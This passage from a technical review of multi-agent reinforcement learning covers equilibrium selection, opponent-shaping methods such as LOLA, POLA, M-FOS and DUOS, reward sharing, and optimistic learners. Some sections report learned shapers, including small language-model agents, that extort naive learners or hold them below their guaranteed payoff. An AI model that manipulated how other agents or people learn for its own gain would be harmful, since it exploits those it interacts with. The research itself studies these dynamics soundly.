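All these theorems and simulations concern simplified learners that store a score or probability for every action, usually know exactly what each action would have earned on average, and play a game with no changing state. None of the proofs covers deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks and noisy estimates of payoffs.

The available evidence on deep learning is indirect. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues note that adaptive-rate methods have made PPO more stable in small games, but that little is known about games with many agents. Cheung and Tao quote a 2017 talk by the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi about a team whose error rate rose from below 25% to about 99.97% after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. Such sensitivity to tiny numerical changes resembles chaos, but one failure can't show whether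 small differences kept growing, and the example did not involve agents learning from each other.

To test for chaos directly, an experimenter could save the state of a multi-agent training run, change one network weight very slightly in a copy, and continue both runs with the same random numbers. The experimenter would measure the distance between the agents' policies in the two runs rather than between their weights, because weights can change without affecting behaviour. Training a single network can also amplify small changes, so the experiment would need a comparison in which one agent learns and the others keep fixed policies. If the gap grew much faster when all agents learned, the interaction between them would be the likely cause. Repeating the test at many points in training would distinguish chaos from a single crossing of a separatrix.

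## Opponent shaping

Most of the learners in the previous sections adjust to the other agents without considering how their own behaviour affects what the others learn. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates so as to steer how another agent learns. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a hunter who keeps going for the stag gives the partner a reason to learn to do the same. A naive learner takes the partner's current policy as fixed and so ignores this effect, whereas a shaper takes it into account. (Researchers use the word "opponent" even when the agents have interests in common.)

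### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) started this research by introducing LOLA. A LOLA agent maximises the return it will get after its partner's next learning step, rather than its current return. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, and suppose for simplicity that each policy has a single parameter, θ₁ or θ₂.

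1. A naive partner will change its parameter by η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. The look-ahead rate η is the step size that the LOLA agent assumes.
2. After that step, the LOLA agent's return will be approximately V₁ + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂).
3. Differentiating this with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which the LOLA agent should move:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second, the shaping term, multiplies the agent's gain from a change in its partner by the agent's influence on the partner's step. The third, the anticipation term, accounts only for the step the partner would take anyway. Foerster and colleagues left it out of their update.

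In the Stag Hunt, the first player's payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), so it gains 4p for each unit by which q rises. The partner's slope is 4p − 3, so each unit by which p rises adds 4 to it. With η = 0.05, the shaping term is 0.05 × 4p × 4 = 0.8p. If both players shape, the probabilities change at the rates

p′ = 4q − 3 + 0.8p and q′ = 4p − 3 + 0.8q.

Adding the two gives (p + q)′ = 4.8(p + q − 1.25), so the separatrix moves from p + q = 1.5 to p + q = 1.25. Without the shaping term, two hunters who start at 0.65 would end up hunting hares, because each has a slope of −0.4. The shaping term adds 0.52, which raises the slope to 0.12, so they end up hunting the stag.

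The share of uniformly random starts that lead to Stag depends on which terms the players include.

| Update, with η = 0.05 | Share of starts that reach Stag |
|---|---|
| Both players follow the ordinary gradient | 12.5% |
| Both add only the anticipation term | 12.5% |
| One adds the shaping term, the other is naive | 20.7% |
| Both add the shaping term | 28.1% |
| Both add both terms | 25.5% |

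Anticipation alone doesn't help here. Predicting the partner's step makes the players move faster, but towards the same outcomes as before.

The shaping term also stops the cycling in Matching Pennies. If x and y are again the distances from the mixed equilibrium, the same look-ahead rate gives x′ = 4y − 0.8x and y′ = −4x − 0.8y, so the players spiral inwards. In the repeated version of the game, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time by the end of training, while naive learners never did. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply here because a LOLA agent uses the other player's payoffs and so is not uncoupled.

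In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the shaping term pushes players further toward defection. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector, so a player who cooperates more often strengthens its partner's incentive to defect. Repeating the game changes this, because each player can then reward the other for cooperating.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Across 50 training runs, naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round and LOLA agents with −1.06, and the LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were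 their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to infer their partner's policy from its moves instead of reading its parameters.

### Repairs to LOLA

LOLA can push agents away from a good equilibrium. At an equilibrium in the interior of the policy space, the ordinary gradient is zero. The anticipation term is also zero, because the partner has no reason to change its policy. But the shaping term contains ∂V₁/∂θ₂, the effect of the partner's behaviour on the agent, which is usually not zero.

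*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a tandem whose two riders face in opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The equilibria are the points where x + y = 1, and the riders' average loss there is zero. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and both extra terms, LOLA riders settle at x + y = 4/3 instead, where their average loss is 4/9. Each pedals too hard because it updates on the assumption that the other will give way.

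Letcher and colleagues' remedy, SOS, uses the full LOLA update but shrinks the shaping term when the gradients are close to zero, or when the term would turn the agents against the direction given by anticipation alone. They proved that SOS converges to a stable equilibrium from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS agents learned tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents did, while agents with only the anticipation term mostly defected.

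A second problem is that when two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. An agent could instead assume that its partner uses LOLA, or that its partner assumes this of it, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) shows that this sequence of higher-order versions need not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the paper's measure of the mismatch between assumed and actual updates rose from 128 for ordinary LOLA to more than 130,000 for the sixth-order version. At a rate of 0.1, it fell from 0.08 to about 0.000002.

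COLA avoids the sequence by training neural networks to produce a pair of updates that each correctly account for the other. It converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates than LOLA. But Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can still push agents away from stable equilibria, disproving the suspicion that inconsistency caused this problem. Consistency changes little in the Stag Hunt. With both extra terms and η = 0.05, consistent updates would raise the share of starts that reach Stag from 25.5% to 29.5%.

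The outcome under LOLA also depends on how the policy is parameterised. Suppose each hunter adjusts a weight θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), instead of p directly. The shaping term weighed against 4q − 3 is then 0.8p × q²(1 − q)² instead of 0.8p. At q = 0.5 it is a sixteenth as large, although the game, the behaviour and the look-ahead rate are the same.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao et al., 2022) found that LOLA agents with neural network policies often learned to defect unconditionally in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where LOLA agents with tabular policies learned tit-for-tat. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour could also behave very differently after a single LOLA update. The paper's method, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. Under the ideal form of POLA, agents that behave identically before an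 update also behave identically after it. That form usually takes too much computation to be practical, but approximations to it learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA did.

### Longer horizons and larger games

All these methods look only a step or so ahead, and they need higher-order derivatives, which are hard to estimate from play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains how a second family of methods avoids both limits by treating the partner's whole learning process as the environment. In M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), an outer agent chooses the policy that an inner agent plays in each episode, and the partner learns between episodes. The outer agent's reward covers many episodes, so it can learn through ordinary reinforcement learning to accept less reward now in order to change the partner's behaviour later.

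A later method, Shaper, merges the two levels into one recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. The network takes recent moves as input because strategies such as tit-for-tat depend on them. Its memory persists between episodes, so it can track how the partner is changing.

Other work has made the first family cheaper. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the opponent is a Q-learner, so it can work through estimates of the opponent's action values instead of simulating parameter updates. Advantage Alignment goes further by changing only how an agent scores its own actions. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified score as

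own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (sum of the others' advantages),

where β sets the strength of shaping. Suppose that βγ is 0.5 and an action costs the agent 0.5 but benefits another agent by 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the action scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent learns to take it more often. If they add up to −2, it scores −1.5. The agent thus learns to help others when things have gone well for it and to harm them when things have gone badly.

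Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and three investors decide which companies to invest in. The original simulation was hardly a social dilemma, so they first made climate spending 70 times as effective. In this modified game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than those trained with PPO.

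*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to shape what opponents believe about each other instead of their policy parameters. This improved behaviour in some controlled games with mixed interests. In richer games with hidden roles, the results were sensitive to the quality of the value estimates and the size of the gradients.

### How much shaping enlarges the better basin

Studies of shaping methods usually report final rewards, which do not directly show how the basins have changed. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the basins directly. They used Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. The method differentiates through several future learning steps and adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how the agent's present policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning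 correction accounts for the policy's effect on other agents' updates.

In Shcherbinin and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the share of starting points on a 21 × 21 grid that reached cooperation rose from 27.0% to 42.6%. The gains were concentrated near the old separatrix, and no starting point that had previously reached cooperation stopped doing so. They trained 100 seeds with each combination of corrections to find out which correction was responsible.

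| Update | Stag Hunt, runs that cooperated | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, runs that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole gain in the Stag Hunt and most or all of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the difference between 32% and 37% is within the margin of error. Larger steps do not explain the gain. When Shcherbinin and colleagues raised the learning rate of ordinary policy gradient until its early steps were as big as Meta-MAPG's, it still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starts. Stronger shaping raised the share of starts that reached cooperation, to 62.8% at the highest strength they tried.

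They also proved that the peer-learning correction enlarges the region of guaranteed convergence around an equilibrium if the correction points towards that equilibrium when nearby. Its direction depends on the game. In their Stag Hunt, the correction pointed strongly towards cooperation from most starting points, but the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above shows that a shaping term can also point the other way.

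The peer-learning correction can be nonzero at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game, as the tandem riders do. Shcherbinin and colleagues recommend phasing it out once the agents are inside the desired basin. Ordinary policy gradient then takes them to the equilibrium, and Giannou and colleagues' local convergence theorem applies again. The phase-out made almost no difference in the Stag Hunt, where 42.5% of 80 runs ended in cooperation with it and 41.25% without it. The best outcome in that game lies in a corner of the policy space, so a small extra push towards the corner does no harm.

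The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. In a cooperative cooking game, agents with the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77, against 3.10 for ordinary training. But one of the 25 seeds scored 117, which accounts for 4.68 of that average, and the median was zero for every method. The version that phased out shaping at a fixed time never learned the task. Phasing out shaping helps only if the agents have already reached the right basin, and with neural networks it is hard to tell when they have.

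### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Against a naive learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a shaper can earn more than it would from mutual cooperation. Suppose the shaper never cooperates after the learner defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the learner cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner's expected average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Partner's behaviour | Partner earns | Shaper earns |
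|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Alternates between cooperating and defecting | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The partner's best reply is to always cooperate, and a naive learner will tend to find this reply. Compared with mutual defection, the partner gains 0.8 and the shaper gains 2.8. This is extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain.

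Two players who both use this strategy soon end up defecting forever, and earn 1 each. But each could earn 1.8 by always cooperating instead, so each has an incentive to cooperate more. If both keep learning, they can extort each other into cooperation. Weis and colleagues credit this explanation to Meulemans and colleagues, who add that agents need a mixture of partners. Extortion is worth learning against naive partners, and playing against other shapers then turns it into cooperation.

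In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google tested whether this could happen without any mechanism designed for shaping. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Such a model can learn in context, meaning it adapts to its partner during an episode while its weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights more slowly, over many episodes. Others can therefore extort an agent by exploiting how it adapts within an episode, while the same agent can learn to extort them through the slower changes to its weights.

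The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds per episode. In half of their episodes they faced another learning agent, and in the other half they faced a fixed strategy with five randomly drawn entries. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried.

Cooperation disappeared in two comparison experiments, and agents ended up defecting. In the first, agents trained only against another learner. In the second, they trained with the same mixture of partners but received, at the start, either a fixed partner's policy or a signal that the partner was another learner. These agents didn't need to work out whom they were facing, so they had less reason to learn in context. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that a variety of partners is not sufficient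 for cooperation. The first changed two things at once, since removing the fixed strategies also removed the initial training on their play.

Weis and colleagues then tested each step of the explanation separately.

1. Agents that trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify a new partner and find the best response within an episode.
2. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of one of these learned to extort it.
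3. Two of the resulting extorters, when trained against each other, became more cooperative, both during each episode and from one episode to the next.

This is good evidence that mutual extortion can produce cooperation, whereas in Merrill and McAvoy's reshuffled populations forgiving strategies led the recovery. But it comes from a single game with small networks. The fixed length of 100 rounds also matters in principle, because a player that can count rounds has nothing to lose by defecting in the last one, and then in the one before it. Weis and colleagues argue that networks of this size are too limited to exploit the ending, but more capable agents might be able to.

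### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues' ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS to language models. Both players start as copies of the same small model, with about two billion parameters, and choose each move by producing a single word or letter. The naive player observes only the previous round and updates its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also observes a running count of past outcomes and updates its weights only after five episodes, so it can learn from how the naive player changes.

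The experiments with two naive learners also provide evidence about equilibrium selection. In the Stag Hunt, nine of ten runs ended with both players hunting hares. In Chicken, every run ended with one player swerving and the other going straight, but which player swerved varied by seed. The game, algorithm and initial language model were the same in every run, so this variation was due to chance.

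Adding a shaper removed this variation. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The same algorithm produced both the naive learner's best result in the table and its worst ones. A shaper steers towards its own best outcome, which is also the partner's best in the Stag Hunt but the partner's worst in Matching Pennies. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it benefited most from mutual cooperation, both players cooperated, and the naive learner earned 2.86. Shaping itself favours neither coordination nor exploitation, so whether it does good depends on the shaper's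 rewards.

The Prisoner's Dilemma result goes beyond extortion as defined above. The naive learner earned 0.10, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting, so its behaviour was not a best response and the outcome was not an equilibrium. The shaper's behaviour during training suggests how this happened. It first cooperated less, then held steady, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally withdrew its remaining cooperation slowly. By then the partner may have tried defection too rarely to discover that it earned more, much like the locked-in Q-learners in the pricing experiments.

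Even when the naive learner started out less cooperative, cooperating only about a quarter of the time, it still ended up with 0.07 per round. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect as shaping, so the shaper did not win merely because it could see more.

The experiments used one small model and two-action games with no conversation between players. They also required a naive learner that updated its weights after every episode against the same partner. A deployed model with fixed weights could not be shaped this way, although Weis and colleagues' results suggest that a model that adapts in context could be.

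### A learned shaping rule

The methods so far differ in the information they need about the other player while running. LOLA needs the other player's payoffs and learning rule, and either its parameters or an estimate of its policy. M-FOS observes both players' policies in simple games. Shaper needs only its own history, but its network combines the policy and the learning method, and researchers have to retrain it for each game.

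Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the learning rule from the policy in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, trains one network to act as a learning rule for another. After each 20-round match, the rule takes what happened as input and outputs how much to change the probability of each action in each situation. The policy starts at random every time. At deployment, DUOS has access to its own payoffs and both players' moves, but not the opponent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

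Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise its user's total reward over 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and some fixed strategies. They also trained opponents to exploit the rule, then trained the rule against those opponents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, after 50 matches between naive learners and the resulting rule, DUOS, the naive learners were cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS was cooperating in only 16.4%. When DUOS played against a copy of itself, the two cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

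With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, those percentages give the naive learner less than 0.7 per round, again below the 1 it could have guaranteed. Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, and the naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depends on changing the policy over time. A naive learner moves towards whatever would have scored well against the policy it has just faced, so a shaper can reward cooperation while the partner is learning it and then withdraw the reward. A fixed strategy can't hold a competent learner below its guaranteed payoff.

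When Lee and colleagues trained the rule against copies of itself, they credited both players with the average of their two returns. This rewarded each copy for helping the other, which makes their cooperation less surprising. The result doesn't show that purely selfish training would have produced cooperation, but it does show that one rule can learn to cooperate with copies of itself while exploiting naive learners.

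In tournaments over five games, DUOS had the highest average score among the methods that played all five, with each game's scores scaled to the same range. It came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings, because methods were ranked by their own reward rather than by their margin over the opponent. In Coins, DUOS had learned almost nothing about shaping and behaved like an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournaments because their reimplementations failed checks against published results. The evidence for shaping is therefore still strongest in games with two players and two actions.

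### When everyone shapes

A method that works well against naive learners could be harmful if every agent adopted it. To examine this, Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA agents with each other and with naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's average reward.

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
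| LOLA agent | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whatever the partner does, and two LOLA agents do best. Going a step further and assuming that the partner also uses LOLA did not help. An agent that did this earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while an ordinary LOLA agent earned −1.04. If every game were like this one, agents would have good reason to adopt shaping, and everyone would benefit.

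Chicken is different. With the payoffs of 6, 2, 7 and 0 from the first section, a driver gains when the other driver swerves, and can encourage this by going straight. If p and q are the probabilities of swerving, the shaping term is −3η(7 − 3p), which always pushes the driver towards going straight. At a high look-ahead rate of 0.2, the full slope is

p′ = −2.2 − 3q + 1.8p.

This is negative for every p and q between 0 and 1, so a shaping driver always ends up going straight. A naive partner learns to swerve, and the shaper gets 7. But if both drivers shape, they crash from every starting point and get 0 each.

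| | Partner is naive | Partner shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 7 and 2, either way round | 2, 7 |
| Shaper | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The choice between learning rules is now also a game of Chicken, because each driver would prefer to be the only shaper but does better to remain naive if the other driver shapes. The crash is not an equilibrium of the original game, since either driver could get 2 by swerving, so the drivers would leave it if they phased out shaping. At a look-ahead rate of 0.05, two shapers avoid the crash and normally end up at one of the two unequal equilibria.

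Trained shapers have the same difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and Shaper both went straight in Chicken, and DUOS did not give way, so their matches consisted mostly of crashes. DUOS averaged 1.52 per round in that tournament and 1.81 in one without Shaper. M-FOS and Shaper also had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves.

Lee and colleagues suggest that these two did badly because they had trained only against naive learners, which always give way eventually. The results for M-FOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma support this. The version trained only against naive learners scored close to the bottom against a copy of itself, while a version whose training included another M-FOS learner cooperated almost from the first match.

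## Changing rewards, starting policies or partners

Opponent shaping depends on how the partner learns. A designer can also change which equilibrium agents reach without modelling anyone's learning, by altering an agent's rewards, value estimation method, starting policy or choice of partners. Some of these changes remove a bad equilibrium, while others shrink its basin of attraction or only make agents more likely to leave it.

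### Valuing the partner's reward

A prosocial agent gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proves that in a Stag Hunt, raising w for either player enlarges the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium, even if the other player stays selfish.

The effect is easy to calculate in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. If the partner hunts the stag, the prosocial agent values Stag at 4 and Hare at 3(1 − w), because the partner would then get nothing. If the partner hunts hares, it values Stag at 3w and Hare at 3. When the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the advantage of Stag is therefore

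4q − 3(1 − w),

so the agent prefers Stag once q exceeds 0.75(1 − w), instead of 0.75. Under gradient ascent, the separatrix is the line where p + q equals the sum of the two players' thresholds.

| Weight on the partner's reward | Separatrix | Share of uniform starts that reach Stag |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| One 1/2, the other 0 | p + q = 1.125 | 38.3% |
| Both 1/2 | p + q = 0.75 | 71.9% |

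Untrained networks usually start near p = q = 0.5. From there, either one agent needs a weight above 2/3 or both need a weight above 1/3, so one agent that weighs both rewards equally is not quite enough.

The hare equilibrium survives at any weight below 1, because an agent that switches to stag while its partner hunts hare sees its value fall from 3 to 3w. Prosociality therefore only shrinks the bad basin in this game. If two hare hunters earned 2 each instead of 3, a weight above 2/3 in one agent would remove the bad equilibrium. That agent would hunt the stag whatever its partner did, and a selfish partner would learn to join it.

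In experiments with pairs of policy-gradient learners, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. When one central agent played the Stag Hunt with four others who did not play each other, making only the central agent prosocial greatly improved coordination. When all five played each other, making one agent prosocial had little effect. In a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

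Prosociality also does little for agents that rarely hunt the stag together by chance, the difficulty that Yasir and colleagues found. On a grid where the stag chased the nearest agent, that agent usually met it alone and learned to avoid it, so making one agent prosocial hardly helped.

In other games, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that weighs both players' rewards equally values cooperation at 3 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector, and defection at 2.5 and 1 respectively. It therefore always cooperates, so a selfish partner learns to defect and the prosocial agent receives 0.

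### How much reward agents must share

If both players in that Prisoner's Dilemma weigh their own and each other's rewards equally, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) look for the least sharing that makes every agent prefer to cooperate. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which they all prefer to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is better against a cooperator if 3 > 5s, and against a defector if 5(1 − s) > 1. The first condition is stricter, so the level is 0.6, and the players have to exchange just over 40% of their rewards.

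In grid games, the level has to be found by training agents. Willis and colleagues first trained PPO agents on their own rewards, then lowered s in steps, continuing each time from the existing policies. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies. If they still learn to cooperate, the selfish outcome probably no longer attracts learners. The table gives average total rewards over five seeds for seven agents in versions of Harvest and Clean Up from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments.

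| Environment | s = 0.33 | s = 0.29 | s = 0.25 | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

So the agents had to give away about 70% of their rewards. At s = 0.29, an agent still values its own reward two and a half times as much as any one other agent's.

The amount of sharing needed also depends on the starting policies. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never learned to compete, learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than these estimates, although more slowly. A moderate amount of sharing may therefore only shrink the selfish basin, while a larger amount removes it. Five seeds are too few to locate the boundary precisely.

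Sharing rewards, even equally, does not remove the hare equilibrium from the Stag Hunt above. If two hare hunters split their combined reward equally, each gets 3, but if one switches to stag alone, each gets only 1.5. The self-interest level does not apply to such games, because Willis and colleagues consider only dilemmas in which cooperating always raises the total reward.

An older approach makes agents dislike unequal rewards. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tests agents that lose reward in proportion to how far others are ahead of them, which resembles envy, or how far they are ahead of others, which resembles guilt. In groups of five playing Clean Up, guilt led two agents to clean consistently, but only when most of the group had this penalty, because selfish agents exploit guilty ones. Envy did not help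 in Clean Up. In Harvest, a single envious agent could prevent overharvesting by fining the others, although the fines cancelled much of the gain.

In the Stag Hunt, neither guilt nor envy removes an equilibrium, since the hunters earn equal amounts in both equilibria. A guilt weight of 0.5 lowers the threshold for hunting the stag from 0.75 to 0.55. An envy weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.82, because envy further reduces a lone stag hunter's reward when the partner catches a hare. Envy, which helped in Harvest, would therefore enlarge the basin of the worse equilibrium here. Wei and colleagues later combined altruism with a preference for equality, applied both to future rewards, and obtained higher and more equal rewards than inequity aversion did in Harvest and Clean Up.

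### How averaging hides the best joint action

Agents that share every reward can still settle on actions that give them less than the highest available reward, as the three-action game in the first section showed. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the Climb game. The table gives the reward both agents receive, followed by three ways the row agent might value each action while its partner chooses at random.

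| Row agent's action | Partner plays first | Partner plays second | Partner plays third | Average | Estimate if decreases are ten times slower | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| Second | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 | 3.33 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 | 5.42 | 6 |

Here too, the action needed for the best outcome has a poor average reward, a problem researchers call relative overgeneralisation. Both agents start by preferring the third action, which gives them 5. The partner then learns that its second action earns 6, and the row agent responds with its second action, which earns 7. Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path and stayed at 7, because an agent that switches to the first action alone gets −30.

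Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw their partner's actions and learned a separate value for every pair of actions. These agents did little better than independent learners because they still averaged those values over what they expected the partner to do.

Optimistic learners give less weight to bad results, assuming that the partner will improve. An agent that remembers only the highest reward from each action compares 11, 7 and 6, and chooses the first action. Hysteretic learners are less extreme. As *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, they use one learning rate to increase an estimate and a smaller one to decrease it. The sixth column of the table shows roughly where the estimates settle when the rate for decreases is ten times smaller. With a random partner, the first action has the highest estimate only if that rate is more than seven times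 smaller.

Lenient learners start optimistic and gradually begin to average. Under the rule in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent ignores a decrease in an action's estimated value with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a temperature that falls as the agent gains experience with that action. At KT = 3 the agent ignores 95% of decreases, and as T approaches zero it becomes an ordinary Q-learner. If both agents have settled on the first action by then, averaging no longer does harm.

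These rules leave the game and its equilibria unchanged but shrink the basins of attraction of the inferior equilibria. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar effect in a small grid game, where ordinary learners mostly settled at a safe location and optimistic learners mostly settled at the best one. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a gentler method, in which optimistic estimates guide exploration. This mainly makes agents more likely to try the best joint action, and so to leave a worse one.

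*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) trains a critic to estimate the value of every joint action. Each agent then updates its policy as if the others will choose whatever is best for that agent. In the Stag Hunt, each agent compares a payoff of 4 for stag with 3 for hare, regardless of what its partner currently does. It always moves towards stag, so hare remains an equilibrium but no longer has a basin of attraction.

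Of the nine methods that Christianos and colleagues compared, only this method reached a best equilibrium in all three of their larger matrix games, which included the Climb game with two and with three agents. But the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state. An approximation that considers agents in pairs needs less computation, but it missed the best outcome in the three-agent Climb game.

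### When optimism backfires

Random rewards can mislead optimistic agents. Suppose that when both agents choose their second action in the Climb game, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. The average is the same, but an agent that remembers the highest reward for each action now prefers the second action to the first. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma, in which occasional high rewards mislead lenient agents, while agents that average their rewards overgeneralise. The paper's method keeps a range of plausible returns for each course of action and filters out returns that suggest miscoordination. In a firefighting game based on the Climb game, agents using this method consistently found the best joint policy with both fixed and random rewards.

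Optimists can also fail when there are two equally good equilibria. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, both agents receive 10 if they both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if they both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they both receive a penalty. Optimists rate the first and third actions equally. If the penalty is 10, choosing between them at random earns 0 on average, which is less than the safe 2 from both choosing the second action. Claus and Boutilier solved this by multiplying each optimistic value by the estimated chance that the partner would choose the matching action.

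If interests conflict, the partner has no reason to do what the optimist hopes. In Chicken, an optimist values going straight at 7 and swerving at 6, so two optimists both go straight, crash and get 0 each. Christianos and colleagues restrict their method to games in which all agents have the same favourite outcome.

### Starting from better policies

A different starting policy can put the agents in the basin of a better equilibrium without changing the equilibria or their basins. Yasir and colleagues did this by first rewarding agents only for hunting. Willis and colleagues report another case, in a Melting Pot game where eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives a reward of 2 divided equally among all agents.

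Five selfish agents, each learning only from its own rewards, ate almost only red mushrooms when they trained together from scratch. Other selfish agents first trained alone, when a green mushroom was worth the full 2, and then additional players were added one at a time. These agents ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others and earned more. They also trained for longer, so their starting policies may not explain the whole difference.

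The same procedure failed in Commons Harvest. Groups of two to four agents harvested sustainably, but once there were five or more, they stripped the trees. Agents keep good starting policies only if they have an incentive to do so in the final game.

### Choosing whom to play with

Agents can also learn to cooperate when they can choose their partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), selfish Q-learners chose their partners after seeing what every other agent had done in its last game. Most learned tit-for-tat, while agents with random partners learned to defect.

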